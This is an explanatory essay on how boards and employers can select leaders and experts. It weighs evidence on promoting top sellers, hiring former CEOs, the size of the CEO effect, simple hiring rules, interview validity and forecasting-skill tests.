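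### Why a firm might promote its top sellers anyway

If staff know that the best seller will become the manager, many will work harder to sell, and the firm may gain more from their effort than it loses through weaker management. Sales figures are also hard to fake and leave little room for favouritism. If firms rewarded teamwork instead, staff could game the measure by putting one another's names on their sales.

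Some of the evidence fits this defence well. Benson and colleagues found that team members who had outsold the newly promoted manager were about 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later than their own sales and rank would predict. Firms also seemed to know what they were giving up, since they put less weight on sales where managers ran larger teams, and so could do more damage, and where commissions already gave staff a strong reason to sell. In an earlier study, Isabella Grabner and Frank Moers found that one bank relied less on current performance when the new job involved different tasks.

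The defence could therefore be right about these firms' policies, but only if the gain in effort was worth at least the 30% the firms lost in managerial quality. Benson and colleagues did not measure that gain. Promotion should also matter less as an incentive for salespeople than for most other workers, because salespeople already earn commission.

If a firm promoted someone to sales manager as a reward for selling, the promotion mainly tells a selector at another company that the candidate could sell, not that anybody judged them a good manager. The same caution applies to a brilliant engineer who became head of engineering, though sales data cannot show how large the problem is among engineers.

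### Chief executives who have done the job before

A board can avoid this mismatch by hiring someone who has already been a chief executive. Boards began to do so much more often in the 2000s. Almost 20% of the chief executives appointed between 2007 and 2009 had held the post at another corporation, compared with fewer than 5% between 1995 and 2002, according to figures cited by Hamori and Koyuncu (2015), in *Experience Matters?*

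Boards have good reasons to expect that hiring a former chief executive will work. Only a chief executive deals with the board, the shareholders and the press as the person finally responsible, so nobody can fully practise that in a lower post. Outsiders can also study a former chief executive's record in published accounts. Poor performers seldom get a second chance at the same level, and those who become chief executives again usually lead a company about a tenth of the size.

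Hamori and Koyuncu tested the idea on the chief executives of the large American companies in the S&P 500 index in 2005. Their sample, described in *The CEO Experience Trap*, was 501 people, about 20% of whom had been chief executives before. In the three years after the appointment, companies led by these experienced chief executives earned a lower return on assets (profit divided by the value of what the company owns) than companies led by first-timers.

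The negative link remained after Hamori and Koyuncu allowed for the company's earlier performance and for whether the new chief executive was an outsider. Either factor could have explained the link. Troubled companies may hire experienced chief executives to rescue them, and an earlier study by Eahab Elsaid and colleagues found that companies which hired former chief executives already had more debt and a higher risk of bankruptcy before the appointment. Former chief executives also usually come from outside and have to learn how the company works.

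They think old habits get in the way. A chief executive who succeeded by cutting costs at one company may keep cutting costs at another that needs new products. Two findings fit this explanation. Results were worst among people who moved straight from one chief executive post to the next, and among those who came from a company of similar size or in a related industry. Their old methods would seem the most applicable, and a board would normally consider their experience the most relevant.

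The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that experience as a chief executive does harm. Only about a hundred people in the sample had it, and the subgroups were smaller. Directors also know things about their company's prospects that do not appear in past accounts, and a board that expects trouble may look for someone who has run a similar company and can start at once. Bragaw and Misangyi (2015) note that the negative findings concern accounting measures. In the study by Elsaid and colleagues, companies that hired former chief executives had lower returns on assets but higher share returns. These studies do show that the expected advantage is missing, even though boards were choosing people who had mostly done well in the same job.

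### How much of a company's performance is due to its chief executive

Past success as a chief executive would predict little if most of it was luck. Researchers try to measure this by dividing the variation in companies' performance into parts associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive, the last of which is called the CEO effect. Quigley and Graffin (2017) report in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* that estimates of this effect are most often near 15%.

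Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of this effect could be chance. Carrier Management (2015) describes his study, which used the results of the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012. The problem is easy to see in an invented company with 20 years of results and four chief executives who served five years each. Suppose none of them made any difference, and the results varied at random around a constant level. Their five-year averages would still differ. On average, these differences would account for

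$$\frac{4-1}{20-1} \approx 16\%$$

of the variation in the company's results, and a careless analyst would credit it to the chief executives. If good and bad luck tend to last, with a correlation of 0.5 between one year and the next, the figure rises to about 35%. These are percentages of the variation within one company, so they are not directly comparable with the usual 15%, which refers to variation across many companies. But they show that chance alone can produce a sizeable CEO effect.

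Quigley and Graffin replied that Fitza's method greatly overstated the role of chance, and that better statistical models still find a large effect. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that more realistic assumptions about chance again produce his original conclusion. The two sides disagree about how luck behaves, for instance how long it lasts, and the results do not settle that. Quigley et al. (2021), some of whom had taken part in the dispute, say there is growing evidence that the CEO effect is large and differs between countries.

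If chief executives account for 15% of the variation in company results, the higher estimate, then the correlation between a chief executive's true quality and the company's result in a given year is the square root of 0.15, or about 0.39. Of two companies picked at random, the one with the better chief executive would do better that year about 63% of the time. If the true share is 5%, it would do so 57% of the time. Either way, a board that judges a candidate by one or two good years is using weak evidence.

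A company's results also depend on the chief executive's colleagues. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle compared 2,687 chief executives with 11,501 other top managers between 2004 and 2017. The other managers had smaller but still important effects on performance. A board that hires a chief executive away from a strong team may therefore be paying for results that the team will keep producing at the old company.

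### Looking competent

When results are this hard to interpret, a board may give more weight to a candidate's manner and appearance. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri tested part of this idea in *A Corporate Beauty Contest* (2017) by showing photographs to nearly 2,000 participants. The participants thought chief executives looked more competent than other people, and heads of large firms more competent than heads of small ones. Chief executives who looked more competent also earned more, but the researchers found no evidence that their companies performed better.

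The study cannot show that boards chose people for their faces, because successful people can afford better clothes and photographers and may learn to look confident. But since appearance was not linked to better company results, a selector has no reason to count it in a candidate's favour. Company results are a noisy measure, as the dispute about the CEO effect shows, so the study could have missed a small link.

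### Boards that have hired before

People usually get better at a task by repeating it and seeing the results, so directors who have chosen several chief executives might choose better ones. Boivie, Gee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do boards learn to hire?*, using data from 1999 to 2020 on the S&P 1500, a broad index of American companies. They judged each new chief executive by the company's performance, adjusted for its circumstances.

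Boivie and colleagues found that boards with more experience of hiring chief executives chose people who performed slightly worse. The effect was consistent, and the researchers found little evidence that experience in a similar setting helped. In a further analysis, they confirmed an earlier finding that boards may learn to dismiss chief executives.

They explain this result by superstitious learning, in which people feel they have learned something but have misread the cause of an outcome. A director serves for about eleven years and a chief executive for about seven, so most directors see only one or two appointments at a company. Each company needs something different, and the effects of an appointment appear late and are hard to separate from other causes. A director who hired a former banker just before a boom may go on to recommend bankers.

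The researchers did not observe what directors believed, so superstitious learning is only a possible explanation for the result. Another is that companies in difficulty recruit directors who have handled such appointments before. And if Fitza is right, much of what the study measured as the chief executive's performance was luck, which no board could have predicted. The result is still a reason for caution about relying on a veteran director's instinct for choosing leaders. Directors probably learn to dismiss chief executives more easily than to choose them, because a board can see that the present one is failing but never sees how the candidates it rejected would have done.

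### When a simple rule beats a complex one

A board with so little to learn from might do better with a heuristic than with an elaborate scoring system. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that heuristics can be more accurate in such situations, as well as faster. A complex method has to estimate from past cases how much each cue matters. When there are few cases, those estimates partly reflect coincidences, which makes predictions about new cases less accurate.

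Luan, Reb and Gigerenzer (2019), in *Ecological Rationality*, express this as a sum:

$$\text{prediction error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{random error}$$

Bias is how far a method's predictions are off on average because it leaves out something that matters. Variance is how much its predictions change with the particular cases it learned from. A simple rule usually has more bias but less variance, so its total error can be smaller. Google once used about 50 million search terms to build a system that predicted how many people would visit a doctor with flu. Other researchers made better predictions using only the number of visits two weeks earlier.

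Luan, Reb and Gigerenzer tested a rule for choosing between two candidates called delta-inference (Δ-inference). The selector starts with the most valid cue. If the candidates differ on it by more than a set amount, the selector picks the one with the higher score and ignores all other cues. Otherwise, the selector goes on to the next cue. For example, if the first cue is an intelligence test and the set amount is 10 points, a candidate who scores 116 gets the job over one who scores 102, however well the second did in the interview.

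The data came from 236 applicants whom an airline had hired and whose supervisors rated them about three months later. Luan and colleagues paired these people and compared the rule with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together. Each method learned from some of the pairs and then predicted the better performer in the others. The rule was more accurate at every sample size, and its lead was largest when there were few pairs to learn from. On average it used fewer than one and a half of the three cues. Three machine-learning methods did no better than the rule.

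Neither method predicted well, and accuracy never reached 63%. The researchers then simulated 1,728 sets of conditions, based on earlier research on hiring, to find out when the rule predicts better.

| Pairs available | How often regression predicted better than the rule |
|---|---|
| 30 | 44% |
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 65% |

The rule did relatively better when one cue was much more valid than the others, since ignoring the rest then loses little. Luan and colleagues' simulations favoured regression, because a weighted sum of the cues was the best possible method in all of them, so the rule's advantage with few data is a serious result. But the advantage is small, and the simulations did not include other simple methods, such as adding the scores with equal weights.

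To work, such a rule must also start with a valid cue. In the airline data, intelligence correlated with later performance at 0.30 and the unstructured interview at only 0.06. The rule's first cue was chosen using data on people whose performance was already known. "Take the candidate with the most experience" is just as simple, but experience predicts performance about as poorly as the interview does.

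A board has even fewer cases than the 30 pairs in the smallest simulation, which strengthens the argument against elaborate formulas. But one or two past appointments are also too few for the board to work out which cue to consider first, so it has to take the order from research on other people's appointments. In another experiment by Luan and colleagues, participants who had made more hiring decisions used the rule more often and changed their method more between jobs. The task had no right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that experienced people use heuristics well.

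Experience is easier to justify as a minimum requirement. A company whose chief executive has died suddenly may need someone who can do the job next week, and experience predicts performance somewhat better at the start of a job. Requiring some relevant experience also has little downside when people do most of their learning early. Neither reason supports choosing the finalist with the most years.

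### Leaders who know the core work

The other main defence of experience comes from Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership. She argues that organisations do better under leaders who are expert in the core work, such as doctors in hospitals and scholars in universities. An expert leader can tell good work from bad without relying on advisers. Specialists may also be more willing to work for a leader whose expertise they respect. If she is right, a hospital board would do better to appoint a good doctor than a professional manager who has run three other organisations.

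In 2011 Goodall compared leading American hospitals in cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Hospitals run by doctors had quality scores about 25% higher on average. She pointed out that a comparison at one moment cannot show that doctors are better leaders. A famous hospital may find it easier to attract a distinguished doctor as its head, or may have a tradition of choosing one. The comparison also covered only hospitals near the top of the rankings, so we can learn little from it about ordinary ones.

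Her study of British universities was stronger because it followed them over time. Research quality tended to improve after a university appointed a more highly cited scholar as its head. This order makes it less likely that success came first and attracted the scholar. But a university that has decided to put more money into research may also look for a leading researcher to run it. Such a university would probably have improved under someone else too.

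A sports season has many games or races, so luck matters less than it does in a chief executive's handful of decisions. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, Goodall found that outstanding former players tended to win more as coaches in American professional basketball. With Ganna Pogrebna, she found that Formula One teams did better under leaders who had been racing drivers. But owners do not assign coaches at random. A famous former player may get offers from better teams, or from owners who are about to spend more on players, and may persuade good players to join. Attracting good players would be a real benefit of hiring a star, but it would not be evidence that stars understand the game better.

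None of these studies establishes that expert knowledge caused the better results, although their agreement across such different fields makes the idea more plausible. The basketball finding also seems to conflict with the evidence on sales, where the best performers became worse managers, but the studies make different comparisons. Everyone in the study by Benson and colleagues already knew how to sell, so it could not show how a manager with no sales background would have done. Most of Goodall's argument is about the difference between people who know the core work and people who don't. A sales team could need a manager who has sold without needing the person who sold the most.

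Goodall's argument is also less helpful for organisations with no single core activity, such as a conglomerate or a large government department, which may do a dozen kinds of work. Where there is a core activity, such as treating patients in a hospital, a board of novices can at least check from public records whether a candidate has practised it, though not how good they were at it.

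## Tests of other ways to select

### When experience can produce skill

Years of practice make people skilled in some jobs but only confident in others. The psychologist Gary Klein admired experts and had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, usually after considering only one option. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but after working together for several years, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they mostly agreed.

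They agree that reliable intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable signs go with particular results, and the person must have had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. A regular environment can still involve luck. In poker, any single bet may lose, but good bets pay off more often than bad ones. Nurses who care for sick newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test does. Stock pickers get plenty of practice but have little to learn from it, because the future prices of individual shares are nearly unpredictable.

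Weather forecasting fits the conditions well. Similar weather patterns recur, and forecasters learn within a day or so whether they were right. They are unusually well calibrated, which *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* links to the feedback they get. Even so, they predict hail less well than temperature or rain. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar, and they think it is the norm.

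A head of strategy may recommend one acquisition and one new market in three years, and learn how they turned out only after leaving. Neither Klein nor Kahneman would accept a strategist's confidence as evidence. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Klein said that decisions like these have enough structure for an executive's intuition to be worth hearing, as long as someone then tests it. Kahneman trusts intuition less when a problem is nearly unique. He also thinks that organisations tend to choose leaders for their overconfidence, and that some leaders known for great successes just took risks that reasonable people would have refused.

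A novice can use these conditions without knowing the field. A board can ask how often a candidate has done each part of the job and how soon the results came in. A head of strategy may be good at setting prices, where sales respond within weeks, but no better than anyone else at choosing countries to enter. A novice will find it harder to tell whether the environment is regular, since that usually takes data on many practitioners. Meeting the conditions also shows only that a person could have become skilled, because some people practise for years under ideal conditions and remain mediocre.

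### What interviews and tests predict

When selectors can learn little from candidates' past careers, they can test the candidates directly. The most common test is an unstructured interview, a conversation that the interviewer can take in any direction. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer on a preset scale. In a work sample test, candidates do part of the job itself. An assessment centre puts candidates through several simulated tasks, such as a difficult meeting, while trained observers score them.

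*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) recalculated how well these methods predict job performance. The table compares the revised figures with Schmidt and Hunter's from 1998. For assessment centres and intelligence tests, the revised figures are those Sackett and colleagues listed in 2023. The last column applies the formula from the first section to the revised figures.

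| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Chance of picking the better of two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.23 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

All of these do better than years of experience, which has a validity of 0.07. The methods with the highest validity mostly test something specific to the job. These figures are averages, and validity varies widely between settings. In about one setting in ten, the validity of structured interviews is below 0.18, so a badly designed structured interview may be no better than an ordinary conversation.

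Interviewers may not notice how little they learn from a conversation. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt he knew each candidate and could foresee how they would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as confident about the next candidate. He later called this confidence the illusion of validity.

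### The dispute over corrections

Most of the revised figures are lower because Sackett and colleagues dropped the large corrections for range restriction described in the previous section. They argue against correcting when there is no sound basis for estimating how much the range has shrunk. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied that the range can shrink considerably even in studies of people already in the job, so leaving out the correction makes good methods look weak.

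Nobody knows how the staff in most of the old studies got their jobs, so the data cannot fully settle this. The correction makes only a modest difference to a single choice. If applicants vary one and a half times as much as employees, it raises a validity of 0.30 to 0.43, and the estimated chance of picking the better of two candidates from 60% to 64%. Both sets of estimates favour structured over unstructured interviews. The two sets also differ less when an employer combines methods. Across all combinations of five common methods, Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 with their revised figures and 0.51 with the older ones.

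A bigger uncertainty for boards is how well any method works for chief executives. These studies cover ordinary jobs, where supervisors usually rate performance.

### Which tests a novice can run

The unstructured interview is popular partly because it requires no specialist, but it is the weakest method in the table. A novice can run a structured interview, but someone who knows the job has to choose the questions and describe what good and bad answers contain. Suppose the question is "Tell me about a time when you closed a failing project". A novice can note whether the candidate names a project, says what they did and gives a result, and can call a former colleague to check. But judging whether closing the project was wise requires knowledge of the business.

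A specialist writes the questions and answer key for a job-knowledge test, and then anyone can mark it. Such a test suits a post in one field. A chief executive would need a test in each of several fields, and could reasonably fail some of them while relying on good advisers.

Work samples differ in who can mark them. Anyone can check whether a mechanic's repaired engine starts, and a clerk can run a programmer's code against tests that another programmer wrote, but a legal opinion needs a lawyer to mark it. For a senior post, a board could give every finalist the same file on a difficult decision and ask what they would do and what else they would want to know. Specialists in finance, operations and law could then mark the relevant parts without seeing the finalists' names. The board would still have to choose the specialists and decide how much each part should count.

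### Managers who overrule the test

An employer with good test results still has to decide whether managers may ignore them. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs, which people often leave within months. The firms introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. New staff then stayed about 15% longer on average.

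Managers could still hire whom they liked, and some often chose a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had been noticing something in the interview that the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with staff who stayed at least as long.

Managers were probably right to overrule the test in some cases, but they could not identify those cases well enough for their discretion to improve hiring. The result concerns routine jobs with a test built on many earlier hires, and a board appointing a chief executive has no comparable test.

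### Combining scores by formula

A selector with several scores can weigh them by judgment or add them up by a fixed rule. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared the two methods. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and human judges in 8. The two were about equally accurate in the other 65.

Formulas outperform human judges largely because they are consistent. People often reach different conclusions about the same case on different days. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

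A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a manager's way of weighing the scores would have a validity of 0.40 if applied consistently, but 40% of the variation in the manager's ratings is random, caused by things such as tiredness or the order of the interviews. The ratings then have a validity of

$$0.40 \times \sqrt{1-0.40} \approx 0.31$$

and the manager picks the better of two candidates 60% of the time instead of 63%. A manager who notices something valid that the scores leave out can make up for this loss, but the managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study evidently did not.

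Kahneman and Klein say that building such a formula takes a body of similar cases, a measurable result and conditions that will not change soon. A chief executive's post has none of these. Klein also doubts that checklists help in complex and ambiguous situations, because it takes expertise to tell whether a condition on the list applies. Kahneman thinks checklists help most in those situations, because they restrain overconfidence.

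A board can get some of the benefit of consistency without any past cases. Before meeting the candidates, it can agree on a few qualities and how to score them, then have each director score every candidate alone and add up the results. The directors have no formula for choosing which qualities the company needs, and scoring consistently won't correct a wrong choice.

### Scoring forecasts against results

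Much of a senior decision-maker's work involves predicting what will happen, and researchers can measure how well people do this. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews the methods. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the paper defines as twice the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

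In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies, thousands of volunteers predicted political and economic events. Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions, after which the researchers named the most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". Luck cannot explain most of their success. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status the next year, and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was 0.65.

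Atanasov and Himmelstein list the known signs of forecasting skill roughly in order of strength, starting with past accuracy and ending with signs of expertise such as degrees, publications and media appearances.

### Scoring forecasts before the results are in

A selector who can't wait nine months can compare each forecast with the average or median forecast of a large group. Suppose Anna and Ben answer three questions that many other people have also answered.

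| | Group | Anna | Ben | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 70% | 75% | 95% | Yes |
| Question 2 | 20% | 15% | 50% | No |
| Question 3 | 10% | 10% | 40% | No |
| Average score against the group | | 0.003 | 0.162 | |
| Average score against the results | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.275 | |

Ben's answer to the first question is 0.25 away from the group's. Squaring that gap and doubling it gives a score of 0.125. His other two answers score 0.18 each, so his average is 0.162. Anna is well ahead on the day they answer, and she is still ahead once the results are known.

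To see why this works, let *p* be the true probability, *x* a person's forecast and *c* the group's forecast. If the group is right on average, the expected squared gap is

$$E(x-c)^2 = (x-p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

The last term, the random variation in the group's forecast, is the same for everybody, so the best expected score goes to the person closest to the truth. But if the group is typically too high by *b*, the first term becomes (*x* − *p* − *b*)², and the best expected score goes to someone whose forecast is also too high by *b*.

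Peer scoring can fail badly, as a question from a later tournament shows. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Scored against that group, someone who had said 60% would have received a poor 0.67, and someone who had repeated the group's forecast a perfect 0. Scored against the result, the first forecaster would have received 0.32 and the second 1.91. Peer scoring can therefore undervalue people who know more than the group, just as Dunning's judges undervalued people who knew more than they did, so the selector has to know whether the group is any good.

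### The one-hour Forecasting Proficiency Test

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues have tried to shorten the search further. They first posted *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* in 2024, and the current version, the eighth, describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. An earlier version explained a little over 60%, according to a newsletter essay with the same title.

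The 75% refers to differences in participants' average accuracy over many questions. Their test scores account for three quarters of the spread in those averages. The figure does not mean that high scorers are right 75% of the time, or that three quarters of what happens is predictable.

The project's main data came from 1,194 people. They forecast 36 series of numbers (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*). One question was how much US food prices would rise in the year to May 2024 (reproduced in Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*).

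The test has two parts. One consists of real forecasting questions, so although it takes an hour to sit, the selector may wait a month or more for the full score. The other consists of reasoning tasks that a computer can mark at once. One of these checks whether people know that 1 chance in 10 is better than 9 in 100. Merkle and colleagues found that scores on such tasks alone correlated with accuracy at about 0.67, or 45% of the variance. In an earlier group of 170 people recruited on Facebook, the correlation was 0.61 for a set of tasks that took 17 minutes and 0.70 for the full set, which took 103 minutes.

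These figures would be lower on a shortlist. If finalists' test scores varied half as much as the study participants' did, the full test would explain about 43% of the variance among them, and the reasoning tasks about 17%. The tasks also distinguish better among weak forecasters than among strong ones. A third of the superforecasters who took the test scored below the 75th percentile, so the test is more useful for ruling out poor forecasters than for finding the best one. However, a novice can run it without a specialist's help.

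### What sets superforecasters apart

Researchers disagree about what made the superforecasters so accurate. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project chose which questions to answer and when. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event then happens. One forecaster says 60% on the first day and raises it to 95% for the last ten days. Another makes no forecast until the last ten days, then also says 95%. If the score averages only the days on which each had a forecast, the first gets 0.29 and the second 0.005 (lower is better), although the first was at least as well informed throughout.

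*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2025) reanalysed the first two years of the tournament with a model that separates ability from such choices. The benefits the original researchers found from training and teamwork mostly shrank, and some disappeared or reversed. Superforecasters also differed from the rest partly in their strategic choices, so it is hard to say why they performed better.

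Barbara Mellers, who led the original study, replies in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training* that knowing which questions to answer, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. She has proposed a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. In *Individual foresight*, Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) scored 9,694 forecasters over four years with measures that account for timing. They too found that training and teamwork may not help, but superforecasters still did well on the measure the researchers preferred.

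There is therefore little doubt that the superforecasters are accurate, but it is less clear why. How much the reason matters to a selector depends on the post. An investor can often wait to bet until the picture is clear, but a chief executive may have to decide early.

### Superforecasters against specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 directly compared superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts on subjects such as climate technology, nuclear weapons and AI. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had answers by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that may be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored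 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The comparison used 38 questions, several of them closely related, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. Their relative performance also varied by subject, which the averages don't show. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, compared with 10% for the superforecasters. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. A selector who only wants short-range forecasts of slow-moving numbers may therefore not need an expert.

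### How far forecasting skill matters for leading

A leader who forecasts well should make fewer bad decisions, and a board can test this skill without knowing the business. But the tests use questions written by someone else, with clear answers known within months or a few years. A chief executive also has to notice which questions matter and persuade people to act on the answers. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions had no clear relation to people's views about risks later in the century, so skill at short-range forecasting is little help in choosing between two long-range visions.

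None of these studies followed forecasters into senior posts. Selectors could reasonably use a forecasting test as one score among several, mainly as a reason to doubt a candidate who does very badly.

### Averaging several experts

A selector who needs an answer rather than a person may not need to find the best expert. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters. Averaging helps more when the experts' errors are more independent. If four experts' errors are independent, the typical error of their average is half as large as one expert's. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is 79% as large, and averaging a hundred experts only reduces it to 71%.

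Kahneman advises asking people to write down their conclusions before a meeting, since the first person to speak influences the rest. This cannot correct a mistake that everyone had already made before the meeting. For example, DellaVigna and Vivalt found that the average forecast of a social science experiment's results was quite informative, but that forecasters typically expected larger effects than the experiments produced.

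The selector must still judge who knows enough to be included in the average, which matters given how badly the public did in the tournament. The selector must also judge whether the experts formed their opinions separately. A company still needs a person to run it, but its board can average several people's separate scores for each candidate.

### Outside assessors

A board can hire a search firm or a panel of specialists to judge the candidates. Assessors who know the field can evaluate work that the board cannot follow. But the board still needs a way to judge the assessors, just as it needs a way to judge whoever issues credentials, and experience in assessing people is weak evidence of skill at it. James Shanteau's 1992 review of professional judgment, which Kahneman and Klein summarise, lists personnel selectors, stockbrokers and psychiatrists among the occupations in which experienced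 people performed poorly. Selectors seldom get prompt or complete feedback.

A novice can test assessors' reliability by giving two of them the same anonymous work samples to see whether they agree, and by including one sample twice, without telling them, to see whether each assessor rates it the same way both times. Assessors who fail these checks are unreliable, but those who pass may still share a mistake, as two well-trained phrenologists would. The board must also judge the assessors' interests, for instance whether a search firm is paid only when someone takes the job.

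### Trial periods

A trial period is a long work sample. Schmidt and Hunter reported a validity of 0.44 for job tryouts, and Sackett and colleagues did not update that figure in their revised list. An employer learns more from a trial when more results arrive before it ends.

Suppose again that one candidate in ten succeeds 60% of the time and the rest 50%. A salesperson who succeeds in 72 of 120 independent attempts over six months has a 55% chance of being one of the better candidates. A chief executive who makes two major decisions in that time, both successful, has only a 14% chance, even if the results are known by the end of the trial. Strong candidates may also refuse to leave a secure post for a trial, and those who accept have a reason to favour decisions that look good quickly. The selector must also be able to recognise success and tell how much of it the person on trial caused.

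### Pay by results

Paying only for results can keep weak candidates away when output is easy to count. In 2000 Edward Lazear described how Safelite, an American firm that replaces car windscreens, switched from hourly wages to payment for each windscreen fitted. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest from the firm attracting and keeping faster workers. Safelite could count the windscreens and trace a bad one to the person who had fitted it.

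A chief executive's results are much harder to attribute. Even on the higher estimate, chief executives account for 15% of the variation in company performance, so most of the variation in a bonus tied to that performance comes from other causes. Pay by results also fails to deter people who are sincerely mistaken, as does Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract for advisers. Of two equally able candidates, the overconfident one will find the offer more attractive. The board still has to decide which results count, over how many years, and how much to allow for a booming industry, just as it would when judging a candidate's track record.
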